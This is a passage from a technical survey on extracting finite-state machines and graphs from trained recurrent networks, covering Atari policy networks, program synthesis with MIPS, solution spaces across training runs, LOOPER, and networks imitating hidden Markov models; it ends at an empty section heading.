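Using a tolerance also weakens the argument that a finite machine guarantees correct answers on strings of any length. Two histories with nearly the same hidden vector can still lead to different outputs later if the updates magnify the difference. In the parity network, the updates shrink small differences near ±0.995, so the approximation is safe. For van Rossem and Saxe's network, the evidence of lasting correctness comes from the test on strings of 10,000 symbols rather than from the extracted machine.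 Repeating the extraction with several tolerances, much as Blair and Pollack compared two grids, would show how much each machine depends on the tolerance.

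## Extracting machines from game-playing and algorithmic networks

Slimi and colleagues had to divide the range of input numbers into classes before extracting a machine. Nobody can do this by hand for a network that plays a video game from the screen, because each input is an image with thousands of pixels. Unlike the Tomita languages, such a game also has no known correct machine to compare the extracted one with.

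Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained additional networks to turn the images and the hidden vectors into discrete codes. They worked with policy networks, which choose an action at every time step. The first layers of such a network reduce the image to a shorter list of numbers, called features. A recurrent layer combines the features with the previous hidden vector to produce a new one, which the network uses to choose its action.

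### Inserting a quantised bottleneck

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Koul and colleagues round every unit of the code to −1, 0 or 1, and call the result a quantised bottleneck network. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Train the policy network in the usual way.
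2. Run it and record its features and hidden vectors.
3. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden vectors.
4. Insert both into the policy network, so that the recurrent layer receives only decoded values.
5. If the score drops, fine-tune the combined network to reproduce the original network's action probabilities.
6. Run it again. Create a state for each distinct code of the hidden vector, and enter every observed transition in a table with one row per state and one column per observation code.
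7. Minimise the table, and merge observation codes that have the same effect.

Training in step 3 relies on slopes, but the slope of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Koul and colleagues therefore compute the weight changes as if there were no rounding. They also replace tanh in the code units with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around x = 0 and so makes the value 0 easier to learn.

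In the one-unit parity network, a single code unit could map every positive value to 1 and every negative value to −1. The combined network would then have two hidden vectors and still compute parity. The autoencoder learns where to put its boundaries instead of using fixed intervals. But because it is trained to reduce the average reconstruction error, it gives little weight to rare hidden vectors, even when they are important for behaviour.

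Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which the correct machine was known. It recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 settings across three small artificial environments. On the Tomita languages, the size of the code affected the result. For language 5, a 16-unit code produced the correct four-state machine, while an 8-unit code produced a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy.

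### Six Atari games

The Atari networks had 32 recurrent units, and Koul and colleagues used codes of 64 or 128 units for the hidden vector. A code of 64 three-valued units has about 3 × 10^30 possible values, but the networks produced at most a few thousand of them. The table gives the range over four combinations of code sizes:

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after minimisation | Observation codes after minimisation |
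|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | Not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | Not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy performs an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, whatever is on the screen. Koul and colleagues point out that this is hard to notice by watching the game. There is strong evidence that the Bowling policy ignores the screen. The autoencoder gave every Bowling image the same code even before minimisation, so the recurrent layer received identical features at every step, and the network still scored 60 without fine-tuning.

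In the Pong machine, each observation code always leads to the same next state, whatever the current state is. Koul and colleagues conclude that the policy needs no memory and maps images to actions. They found that the policies for Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders use both memory and observations, but did not work out what the individual states mean.

Fine-tuning changes the network, so the extracted machine describes the combined network after fine-tuning, which may differ from the network the researcher set out to explain. This is not a concern for Freeway and Bowling. In Breakout, the final network scored only about half as much as the original, so the eight-state machine must leave out something important. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to the rare situation where the player has cleared the first board and must press the fire button to continue, which the combined network never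 did.

Two policies can get the same score and still act differently. In Pong, every policy that wins all the points gets the maximum score of 21. Fine-tuning towards the original action probabilities should improve fidelity, but measuring that would require comparing the two networks' actions on the same images.

### Decisions that minimisation hides

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020), two of the same researchers report that they could not work out from a minimal machine how a policy makes its decisions. Minimisation preserves the machine's actions, but it can merge states that belong to very different moments in a game. In Boxing, images of the player landing a punch, taking one and standing at a distance were all inputs to the same state.

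Gaps in the table probably contribute to this. Suppose a recorded game has four steps, in which the network outputs up, down, up, down after the observation codes a, b, c and d. Each code occurs only once, so no recorded continuation distinguishes the two "up" states or the two "down" states, and minimisation can merge each pair. In the resulting machine, a and c lead to "up" while b and d lead to "down". This looks like a policy that reacts to images without using memory, but a network that alternated regardless of the images would have left the same record. The Pong tables had almost as many observation codes as states, so the three-state machine is weak evidence that the policy doesn't use memory.

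Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine instead and simplify only its diagram:

- They replace a chain of states without branches by a single arrow, labelled with its length.
- They unroll loops that the policy passes through only once.
- They merge parallel arrows between the same two states.
- They collapse the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect.

The states that remain are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. Danesh and colleagues find which parts of the image matter at a decision point by taking two images that lead to different branches and calculating how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the images' codes.

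They then use functional pruning to test whether a decision matters. They remove the branches at a decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and send the policy down the most frequent branch instead. If the score doesn't fall, they make the removal permanent. Pruning changes the policy's behaviour, whereas the four simplifications above only change the diagram.

Danesh and colleagues trained new networks of much the same design on seven Atari games. These are the results for the smaller of their two code sizes:

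| Game | States in the full machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in the minimal machine | Decision points in the minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
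| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The Boxing machine never branches, but its minimal version branches at every state, so someone who saw only the minimal version would wrongly conclude that observations guide the policy throughout. After pruning, all seven policies were fixed sequences of actions, with no loss of score. Policies trained with a different learning algorithm gave the same result.

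With the larger code size, a Pong machine had one decision point that the policy reached once per round and that led to three loops. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. The pixel analysis highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which misleadingly suggests that the policy was aiming. Pruning left a single routine, which still won every point.

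This finding is limited because the games were deterministic. Replaying a recorded sequence of actions always produces the same score, so some fixed sequence must work. Pruning shows that the policies didn't need their observations, but the unpruned policies did respond to them. Pruning them also can't show how the networks of Koul and colleagues worked, because those were different networks. The two Bowling policies, for instance, worked differently, since the later one distinguished more than 500 observation codes.

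On control tasks with random variation, some decisions did matter. For CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, pruning left a machine with four states and two decision points. The cart moves left until the pole's velocity becomes positive and then moves right, and the pole's angle also affects when it switches back. The pruned machine kept the maximum score of 500. For Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points, and the machine still had 1,387 states. In randomised versions of Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether their method had failed or the networks had memorised many separate action sequences.

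### From a table to a program

Even a correct machine can be too large to read. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to replace the table with a short program. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), looks for numbers encoded in the hidden vectors and then for formulas that connect them. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that solves the task perfectly.
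2. Transform the hidden space to make the weights as simple as possible, and round weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. Group the hidden vectors and assign each group a code made of bits or integers. The network's update then becomes a lookup table.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and insert them into a Python template.

Binary addition shows how bit codes work. The network reads one digit of each number per step, and its hidden vectors form four tight clusters that represent two bits, the latest digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS recovered the usual rules from the table: the new digit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the two input digits and the old carry) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

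MIPS matches clusters with bits by trying every assignment and keeping the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 2 × 10^13 for four, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

Integers appear as evenly spaced points. For example, if a hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The values equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so k is the stored integer. With several integers, the points form a slanted grid in several dimensions, and MIPS finds its axes by a similar calculation.

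The program can be far shorter than the equivalent machine. To output the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS produced a program that stores five integers, shifts them along at each step and adds them up. If the inputs were digits from 0 to 9, a finite-state machine would need 100,000 states. A program needs only one variable to output the sum of all numbers so far, but no finite number of states is enough for that task.

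Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and obtained a perfect program for 32. Some of the results were:

| Type of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of two numbers | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running sum modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
| Parity | All bits so far, last two, last three | Last four |
| Sum of recent numbers | Last two to last seven | – |
| Minimum, maximum or most frequent number so far | – | All five tasks |
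| Division of a binary number | – | By 3, 5 and 7 |

They identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, the grid of hidden vectors was slightly distorted or noisy, so a few table entries were wrong and no simple formula fitted. A person could still recognise the intended formula from such a table, but the automatic search could not. Other networks stored information in a continuous quantity, which has no correct division into integers. This happened in the tasks that require finding the most frequent number.

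The 52% success rate was measured under favourable conditions. Michaud and colleagues had removed all tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly. For each remaining task, they chose the smallest successful network they could find, which someone explaining an existing network can't do. Sixteen tasks needed only one hidden unit.

Success also refers to the program's accuracy, not its fidelity to the network. The program and the network may give different outputs on sequences longer than the 10 or 20 elements tested. Michaud and colleagues formally verified that the addition program is correct for binary numbers of any length, but the proof doesn't cover the network.

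### Larger policies

Later work on policies has mostly pursued control and verified performance rather than explanation. In an early extension, *A²*, Lu and Liu (2019) applied the bottleneck to a network that holds an underwater platform in place against currents stronger than its thrusters. The minimised machine was still too large to understand, so they kept only the states that the network visited under many different patterns of disturbance. In about 70% of test episodes, the network cycled between some of these states, each corresponding to thrust at its limit. Lu and Liu say they still can't fully understand the network.

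With three-valued codes, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of code units. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this growth by giving each state its own unit. They record a policy's observations and actions, then train a second recurrent network to choose the same actions while passing its memory through a layer of, say, three of these units. They can then extract a machine from the second network by trying every combination of state and observation. Unlike Koul and colleagues' code, this layer also allows random transitions between states.

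Hudák and colleagues used planning problems with up to 520,000 possible situations, and machines with three states performed almost as well as the original networks. On the largest problem, which involves a drone, the network scored 0.61 and the machine 0.58. Because the machine is finite, they could calculate its performance exactly, but they could only estimate the network's.

A policy with only three states can still be hard to read, because the action in these machines depends on both the state and the observation. One of the problems has about 158,000 possible observations, so a complete table for three states has about 474,000 entries. The method also never examines the original network's hidden vectors, so it supports claims about what the policy does, but not about how the network stores its memory.

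Small machines worked less well when a single policy had to handle many versions of a problem. On one such problem, the performance gap between the network and the machine widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues trained the second network without the discrete layer, it matched the original, so the restriction to a few states had caused the gap. This suggests that the policy relied on a richer memory than the machine could hold.

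### Linear recurrent layers and language models

Some recent language models use recurrent layers again, in the form of state-space models and other linear recurrent networks. These layers update the hidden vector by multiplying it by a matrix that may depend on the input, without applying a function such as tanh. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) describes how to write any finite-state machine into such a layer. For parity, let (1, 0) stand for Even and (0, 1) for Odd. The matrix for the symbol 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and the matrix for 1 swaps its two entries.

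In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted machines from trained linear networks. Their networks move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, much as a person does sums on squared paper. The grid serves as unlimited external memory, so the network needs only a finite number of states. It learns from recordings of a hand-written program's actions, without access to the program's internal states.

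The extraction method joins hidden vectors that are closer together than a set tolerance, then merges the resulting states until the machine is deterministic. If a conflict arises, it halves the tolerance and starts again. In one case, the machine stopped changing after 23 recorded runs. For a variant whose matrices contain probabilities, keeping the most probable transition in each case is enough.

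Papazov and colleagues present proofs that eight extracted machines are correct for inputs of every length. The machines add numbers, multiply them or simulate any other program written on the grid. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, generated the proofs, and the researchers verified them. To extend a proof from a machine to its network, they must assume that no further run of the network would change the extracted machine or, for the variant with probabilities, that the hidden vector never drifts far from the intended state. Tests support these assumptions but can't prove them. In these tests, some networks added two 5,000-digit numbers in about 50 million consecutive steps without an error.

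These networks are tiny compared with language models. The one that simulates other programs has 15 hidden units and 4,335 parameters. According to *GHOST* (2026), the state-space language model Mamba-2 1.3B has 64 × 64 × 128 hidden activities in each of its 48 layers, or about 25 million in total. Papazov and colleagues' networks also use full matrices, whereas many state-space models use diagonal ones, in which no hidden unit directly affects another. Papazov and colleagues cite proofs that diagonal matrices limit how well a model can track states, so their results may not apply to those models.

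Very little work seems to exist on extracting machines from recurrent language models. A limited literature search found no finite-state machine extracted from the hidden vectors of a trained state-space or linear recurrent language model, although such work may exist.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds machines from the activity logs of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. It arranges the logged sequences in a tree, as Merrill and Tsilivis did with strings, but then merges all states that follow the same type of activity. It also drops most transitions that occurred only once. For an airline's customer-service agent, the resulting machine had 6 states when the log distinguished only broad types of message, and 18 when it distinguished individual tools. Each state records only the latest activity, so such a machine couldn't even represent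 parity, and it contains no information about the model's hidden activities.

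## Networks trained on the same task that yield different graphs

The network that Koul and colleagues trained to play Bowling worked differently from the one trained by Danesh and colleagues. Even if a graph describes one network well, we may learn little from it about another network trained on the same task. To separate the effects of the task from those of the individual network, researchers have to extract graphs from many networks that perform equally well.

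Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) did this for three tasks in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*. They began with a network small enough to map completely.

### Three ways to hit one target

The small network has two units, four weights and no input. Its hidden vector starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. What happens later doesn't affect the training error. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 copies from random initial weights and found different kinds of solutions. Some settle on a stable fixed point near the target, some cycle forever, passing near the target each time, and some pass near it and then decay to zero.

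They also analysed a linear version with the update h′ = Wh, which has to reach the target in two steps. The three kinds of solution are easy to write down for this version:

| Rows of W | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
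| (0.5, −0.25) and (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.25, 0) | (0.06, 0) |

All three have zero training error, so only their later behaviour distinguishes them. Reversing the signs of all four weights in any of them gives another solution, because the two sign changes cancel. But no continuous path of perfect solutions connects W to −W, because the lower left weight would have to pass through zero, and its product with the sum of the two diagonal weights must equal 1. Turner and colleagues found such gaps in the non-linear network too, where some solutions form a continuous surface and others form separate islands. They conclude that the initial weights largely determine which kind of solution training reaches.

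### Reducing a network to its inputs and outputs

For each of the three larger tasks, Turner and colleagues trained 400 simple tanh networks with 20 to 50 units, stopping each at the same low training error. The last column of the table shows the share of networks that yielded the most common graphs.

| Task | What the network has to do | Training range | Most common graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed discrimination | Compare the strengths of two pulses | Strengths from 2 to 10, delays of up to 24 steps | Eight graphs, 69% |
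| Interval discrimination | Report which of two intervals was longer | 10 to 30 steps | Four graphs, 88% |
| Interval reproduction | Wait as long after a "Set" pulse as "Set" came after "Ready", then output a "Go" pulse | 20 to 50 steps | Four graphs, 93% |

These tasks depend on movement from one place to another, so a graph of fixed points would miss most of what the networks do. Turner and colleagues instead build the graph from whole trajectories:

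1. Run the network without input from a chosen hidden vector. Turn the trajectory into a chain of nodes, each labelled with the network's output.
2. Apply the task's pulses at suitable points along the chain, and record the hidden vector right after each pulse.
3. From each of these vectors, run the network without input until it enters a cycle or almost stops. Add the new trajectory as a branch, joined to the old one by an edge labelled with the pulse.
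4. Merge the new branch with an existing one from the point where the two converge.
5. Shorten the graph with rules that each apply to at most four nodes, until no rule applies.

Each remaining node represents an area of hidden space with a single output and the same past and future inputs. To decide whether two trajectories have converged, the algorithm computes

score = 2|h₁ − h₂| / (v₁ + v₂),

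where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the next steps that the network takes from h₁ and h₂. It looks for runs of consecutive steps with scores below a threshold. Suppose two vectors are 0.02 apart. If the network moves 0.1 per step, the score is 0.2. If it moves only 0.001 per step, the score is 20, and the algorithm is far less likely to merge them. The tolerance therefore shrinks where the network moves slowly, whereas van Rossem and Saxe used one distance everywhere.

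The compression discards how long each movement takes. The graph for interval reproduction therefore can't predict when the network will output Go, although the task is entirely about timing. The graph also covers only pulses in the order the task allows, because trying every pulse at every point would produce exponentially many trajectories. Turner and colleagues use the graphs to sort networks into types, which requires less detail than predicting outputs.

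### Two networks that reproduce an interval

Two of the networks trained on interval reproduction have quite different graphs. In one, the Ready pulse starts the hidden vector on a nearly circular path, and the Set pulse sends it to another region, from which it travels to the output. The other network uses a single path for both waiting periods. Ready starts the hidden vector along this path, Set moves it back to an earlier point, and the network outputs Go when the vector reaches the end.

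| Event | Network with a cycle | Network with a single path |
|---|---|---|
| Ready arrives | It enters a cycle | It enters a path that ends in Go |
| Set arrives | It moves to a separate path that ends in Go | It moves to another point on the same path |
| Set never arrives | It stays on the cycle | It outputs Go anyway |

In the first graph, one node has a loop that requires no input. The second graph has a loop labelled Set instead, because Set returns the network to the node it is already in.

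A simplified calculation shows why the training trials can't separate the two. Suppose the cycle takes 80 steps, the single path takes 60, and both networks are perfect within the training range:

| Steps from Ready to Set | Correct wait after Set | Network with a cycle | Network with a single path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 110 | 110 | 30 | Go comes 50 steps before Set |

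After 110 steps, the cycle is back where it was after 30, so the first network waits 30 steps. The real networks differed in the same way when Turner and colleagues lengthened the interval. One kept cycling, and the other produced Go before Set arrived. The first graph also shows that its network can respond to another Set pulse after Go, which was not apparent from the network's activity during training.

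Testing networks outside their training range (extrapolation) is a good way to check an extracted graph because networks with equal training error can fail there in different ways. But the algorithm partly guarantees the agreement here. Step 3 runs the network for much longer than any training trial, so the graph already records what happens when Set is late. A stricter test would be to predict the unusual behaviour from ordinary training activity alone.

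Turner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a network's type of graph from features of its training activity, such as how sharply the trajectory between Ready and Set curves. The classifier did better than chance on networks it had not been trained on, but it confused the two most common types, which behave alike until after the Go pulse.

A network's design also affects which graphs appear. Turner and colleagues trained 400 GRU and 400 LSTM networks to reproduce intervals. The most common graph among the GRU networks didn't occur in any of the 400 simple networks, but some other graphs occurred in all three designs.

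### Building a graph from recordings

An algorithm called LOOPER makes the stricter kind of prediction. Brennan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *One dimensional approximations of neuronal dynamics reveal computational strategy*, designed it to work from recorded activity, without access to the weights. It can therefore analyse brains as well as artificial networks. The algorithm assumes that a noisy system stores information reliably only if its activity follows separate, stable paths, and it reconstructs those paths as follows:

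1. For each recorded hidden vector, take the vector that came next in the recording. Estimate the probability of moving to any other recorded vector from its distance to that next vector, with nearer vectors more probable. This gives a large table of transition probabilities.
2. Group vectors whose rows in the table are similar, since they lead to much the same places. Choose the number of groups by weighing the information lost against the size of the reduced table.
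3. For each group, find the most likely route that leads back to it. Combine similar routes into one-dimensional paths, and choose the number of paths that best fits the recordings.
4. Assign every moment of every trial to a path and a position along it.

The result is a graph of paths that split and merge. Where two paths merge, LOOPER infers that the network has lost the information that distinguished them. Like Jacobsson's CrySSMEx, LOOPER groups vectors by what follows them, but it doesn't use the network's outputs. It found no stable paths in an untrained network.

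Brennan and colleagues extracted a graph from a network of 100 LSTM units with noise added to its activity. The task came from an experiment in which monkeys felt two vibrations, one after the other, and reported which had the higher frequency. The first frequency was 10, 20 or 40. According to the graph, the network first encoded all three values separately, but the paths for 20 and 40 merged before the second vibration began.

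A network that forgets whether the first frequency was 20 or 40 can still answer every training trial correctly, because different second frequencies followed the two values. For example, 25 followed only 20, so the answer to 25 was always "higher". But the merger implies specific errors on new pairs:

| First frequency | Second frequency | In the training data | Correct answer for the second | Answer implied by the graph |
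|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | Yes | Lower | Lower |
| 20 | 25 | Yes | Higher | Higher |
| 40 | 30 | Yes | Lower | Lower |
| 40 | 50 | Yes | Higher | Higher |
| 40 | 25 | No | Lower | Higher |
| 20 | 30 | No | Higher | Lower |
| 40 | 15 | No | Lower | Lower |
| 20 | 50 | No | Higher | Higher |

The network gave the answer predicted from the graph for the four new pairs on 99% of trials. This is strong evidence for the graph, because the predictions were two consistent errors and two correct answers, and ordinary inaccuracy would not have produced that pattern.

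In some training runs, the paths for 10 and 40 merged instead of those for 20 and 40, and the networks performed just as well on the training data. In the training pairs, no second frequency that follows 40 also follows 10 or 20, so a network can merge 40 with either one. It has to keep 10 and 20 separate because 15 follows both and requires opposite answers. A network that merges 10 and 40 should therefore fail on 40 followed by 15, which a network that merges 20 and 40 answers correctly.

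A minimal machine is unique only if the task determines the correct output for every continuation. These training data leave some of those outputs undetermined, so two different machines of the same size fit the data equally well, and training can produce either. A researcher who extracted a graph from a single run might mistake the way that graph merges states for a property of the task.

Brennan and colleagues then changed the training data so that each first frequency shared a second frequency with at least one other. The new network distinguished all three values and answered all the new pairs correctly. This shows that the gap in the data had allowed the shortcut.

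They also compared LOOPER with a method that looks for statistical differences between labelled conditions. That method found that the original network's activities for 20 and 40 still differed during the delay. The difference was real, but the network's errors show that the network did not use it. LOOPER did not separate the two groups of vectors because they had nearly the same transitions.

The graph of the retrained network matched one from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned the task, even though the activity patterns looked very different. In both graphs, one path splits into three after the first vibration, and each of these splits into two after the second. Any system that stores the first frequency and compares it with the second must have the three-way split. The six later paths are more informative, because only the answer matters by then and a minimal machine would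 need just two states. Both systems apparently kept the first frequency for longer than the task required. The match doesn't show that they compare the frequencies by the same mechanism.

LOOPER's results depend on how many neighbouring vectors it considers, and this number should be close to the number of similar trials in the recording. Brennan and colleagues doubt whether one-dimensional paths will suffice for open-ended tasks such as spatial navigation, where the memory may be a continuous map.

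### The same fixed points in different networks

An earlier and larger comparison reached a more reassuring conclusion. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) combined four network designs, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, giving 2,880 networks per task.

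They compared the networks in two ways. The first measured geometry by testing how well a linear transformation could align the hidden vectors of two networks given the same inputs. On this measure, networks clustered by design and activation function. A trained and an untrained network sometimes scored as more similar than two trained networks with different activation functions, so the measure is a poor guide to what a network has learned.

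For the second comparison, Maheswaranathan and colleagues built graphs of networks trained on the three-bit flip-flop. They located each network's fixed points with Sussillo and Barak's search and made each one a node, including the saddles. They then started the network 100 times close to each fixed point and recorded where it settled, which gave the probability of each edge. To compare two networks, they ordered the nodes by output and calculated the distance between the two tables of probabilities. The graphs were very similar across all designs, with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits.

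The other two tasks gave similar results. Networks that generated a sine wave of a requested frequency had one fixed point for each frequency, and the hidden vector circled that point. In the third task, networks added up one of two noisy signals and ignored the other. All designs stored the running total along an approximate line of fixed points, though the arrangement of points on this line varied somewhat with the activation function. The simple networks used a single direction of activity for the addition, while the GRU and LSTM networks spread it over many.

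### Why the two comparisons disagree

Turner and colleagues suggest that the difference is probably due to the choice of tasks and to their use of unexpected inputs. The flip-flop task specifies the output at every moment after any sequence of pulses, so every accurate network has to distinguish eight memories, whereas interval reproduction specifies no output for a Set pulse that comes after 110 steps. They conjecture that a task requiring an informative output throughout allows less variety than one requiring a single answer at the end.

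They have some evidence for this. When they trained their own networks to add up one of two signals, every network formed an approximate line of fixed points. Unusual inputs produced errors of different sizes, but not different kinds of behaviour. However, an informative output at every step can't be enough to guarantee uniformity, because parity also requires one and van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks differed sharply on long strings.

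Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared graphs in a way that favoured agreement. Their distance works only if two networks have the same number of fixed points, so they discarded every network that didn't have the most common number. This removed less than 10% of the networks, but an additional fixed point is the kind of difference that such a comparison should reveal. The flip-flop network in which Ceni and colleagues found two spurious attractors could have been discarded under this rule. The result is better read as applying only to the networks that were kept.

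The two studies define "the same" at different levels of detail. Suppose two interval networks both return to a single resting point after each trial, but one follows the same path for both waiting periods and the other follows a different path for each. Their fixed-point graphs would be identical, with one node each, but their graphs under Turner and colleagues' method would differ. At a finer level, two networks with the same graph of inputs and outputs can have quite different hidden vectors. Anyone who claims that networks share a solution therefore needs to specify which differences count.

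The training objective can also matter. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses a simple model that has to recall a stimulus. Favouring small weights produces recurrent weights that act along a single direction, while favouring low activity spreads the memory over many directions. Networks trained with the same objective may still differ. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes several internal structures that arose with one task and one loss function, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across independent training runs.

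### Balanced and unbalanced data

The examples in the training data affect the hidden space too. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained networks to recognise from a sentence what a user wants, such as a weather forecast or a song. One dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents with nearly equal numbers of sentences. The other, ATIS, consists of questions about air travel, and almost 74% of them have the same intent, finding a flight.

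On SNIPS, the hidden vectors at the ends of sentences formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, was between 0.72 and 0.81 for all nine combinations of design and size in the published comparison. The fixed points without input were much less consistent:

| Network | Units | Stable fixed points | Saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
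| Simple | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Simple | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 4 |

Here the clusters are shared and the fixed points vary, which is almost the reverse of what Maheswaranathan and colleagues found. No network in the table has seven stable fixed points, so an attractor graph could not have a separate node for each intent. The task may explain this. A flip-flop network has to hold its memory through long stretches without input. An intent network only has to give its answer at the last word, so training does little to constrain how it behaves without input. The table has only one count for each configuration, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the design and how much from the random initial weights.

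For ATIS, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues analysed a 64-unit GRU network on the 16 intents that occurred in both the training and test data. Its overall accuracy was 93.7%. Common intents such as flights and fares formed separate clusters, but most of the rare ones fell in one dense region. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 for flights and 0 for questions about meals, which had only six training examples.

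A graph with 16 nodes, one for each intent, would describe the labels in this dataset better than it describes the network. A graph that merged the rare intents could be more faithful to the network, and its overall fidelity would be high even if it made mistakes on those intents. But overlapping clusters don't prove that a network has lost a distinction, as Muškardin and colleagues' networks showed.

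The comparison can't isolate the effect of imbalance because ATIS also has more intents than SNIPS and covers a different subject, and Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used a larger network and different training settings for ATIS. A more direct test would be to remove most of the examples of a few SNIPS intents and retrain the same network.

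## A network that imitates a hidden Markov model without separate attractors

In the intent networks of Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues, the number of stable fixed points didn't match the number of clusters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes a more extreme mismatch in networks that Torre, Viscione and colleagues trained to switch at random between a few kinds of output. These networks have several regions of activity but only one fixed point.

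### A machine that runs on chance

A hidden Markov model resembles a finite-state machine, but its transitions are random instead of determined by input. At each step, the model produces a random output and moves to a random next state (possibly the same one), with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the outputs but not the states.

The simplest model that Torre and colleagues used has two states and three outputs:

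| State | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Chance of staying | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The model typically produces a run of 1s, then a run of 3s, with an occasional 2. The chance of a switch is 0.05 at every step, however long it has been in its current state. The average stay lasts 20 steps, but 23% of stays end within five steps and 13% last more than 40.

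Neuroscientists fit such models to brain recordings and often interpret each state as an attractor. Mazzucato (2022), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior*, discusses recordings from the motor cortex of rats waiting for a reward. A hidden Markov model divided the activity into patterns that lasted from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. Mazzucato pictures each pattern as a well in a landscape, with noise occasionally pushing the activity from one well into another. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* likewise describes states in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys as unstable attractors, where activity lingers for a random time. A network that imitated a hidden Markov model in this way would have one attractor for each state.

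### Training a network to be random

The networks of Torre and colleagues have rectified linear units and the update

h(t) = max(0, W h(t − 1) + U x(t)),

where W and U are weight matrices and max applies to each unit separately. The input x(t) is Gaussian noise, drawn afresh at every step. A linear read-out turns the hidden vector into a probability for each of the three outputs, and the network draws its output from these probabilities. These draws are independent, so they can't produce long runs of 1s and 3s by themselves. The hidden vector has to carry the current kind of output from step to step, and the noise in the input has to cause the switches.

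Two runs of the same hidden Markov model give different sequences, so no step has a single correct output. Training therefore compares a set of sequences from the network with a set from the hidden Markov model. The loss function, the Sinkhorn divergence, matches similar sequences across the two sets and measures how far apart the matched sequences are.

Torre and colleagues used three families of models:

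- linear chains of two to five states, where each state leads only to its neighbours
- a fully connected model with three states
- a cyclic model with four states in a ring

They varied the number of units and noise inputs, trained each configuration from three random starts, and kept only the runs that converged. More noise inputs improved the match with the target model, but adding units beyond 150 made little difference. The main analysis covers networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs.

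### A single fixed point

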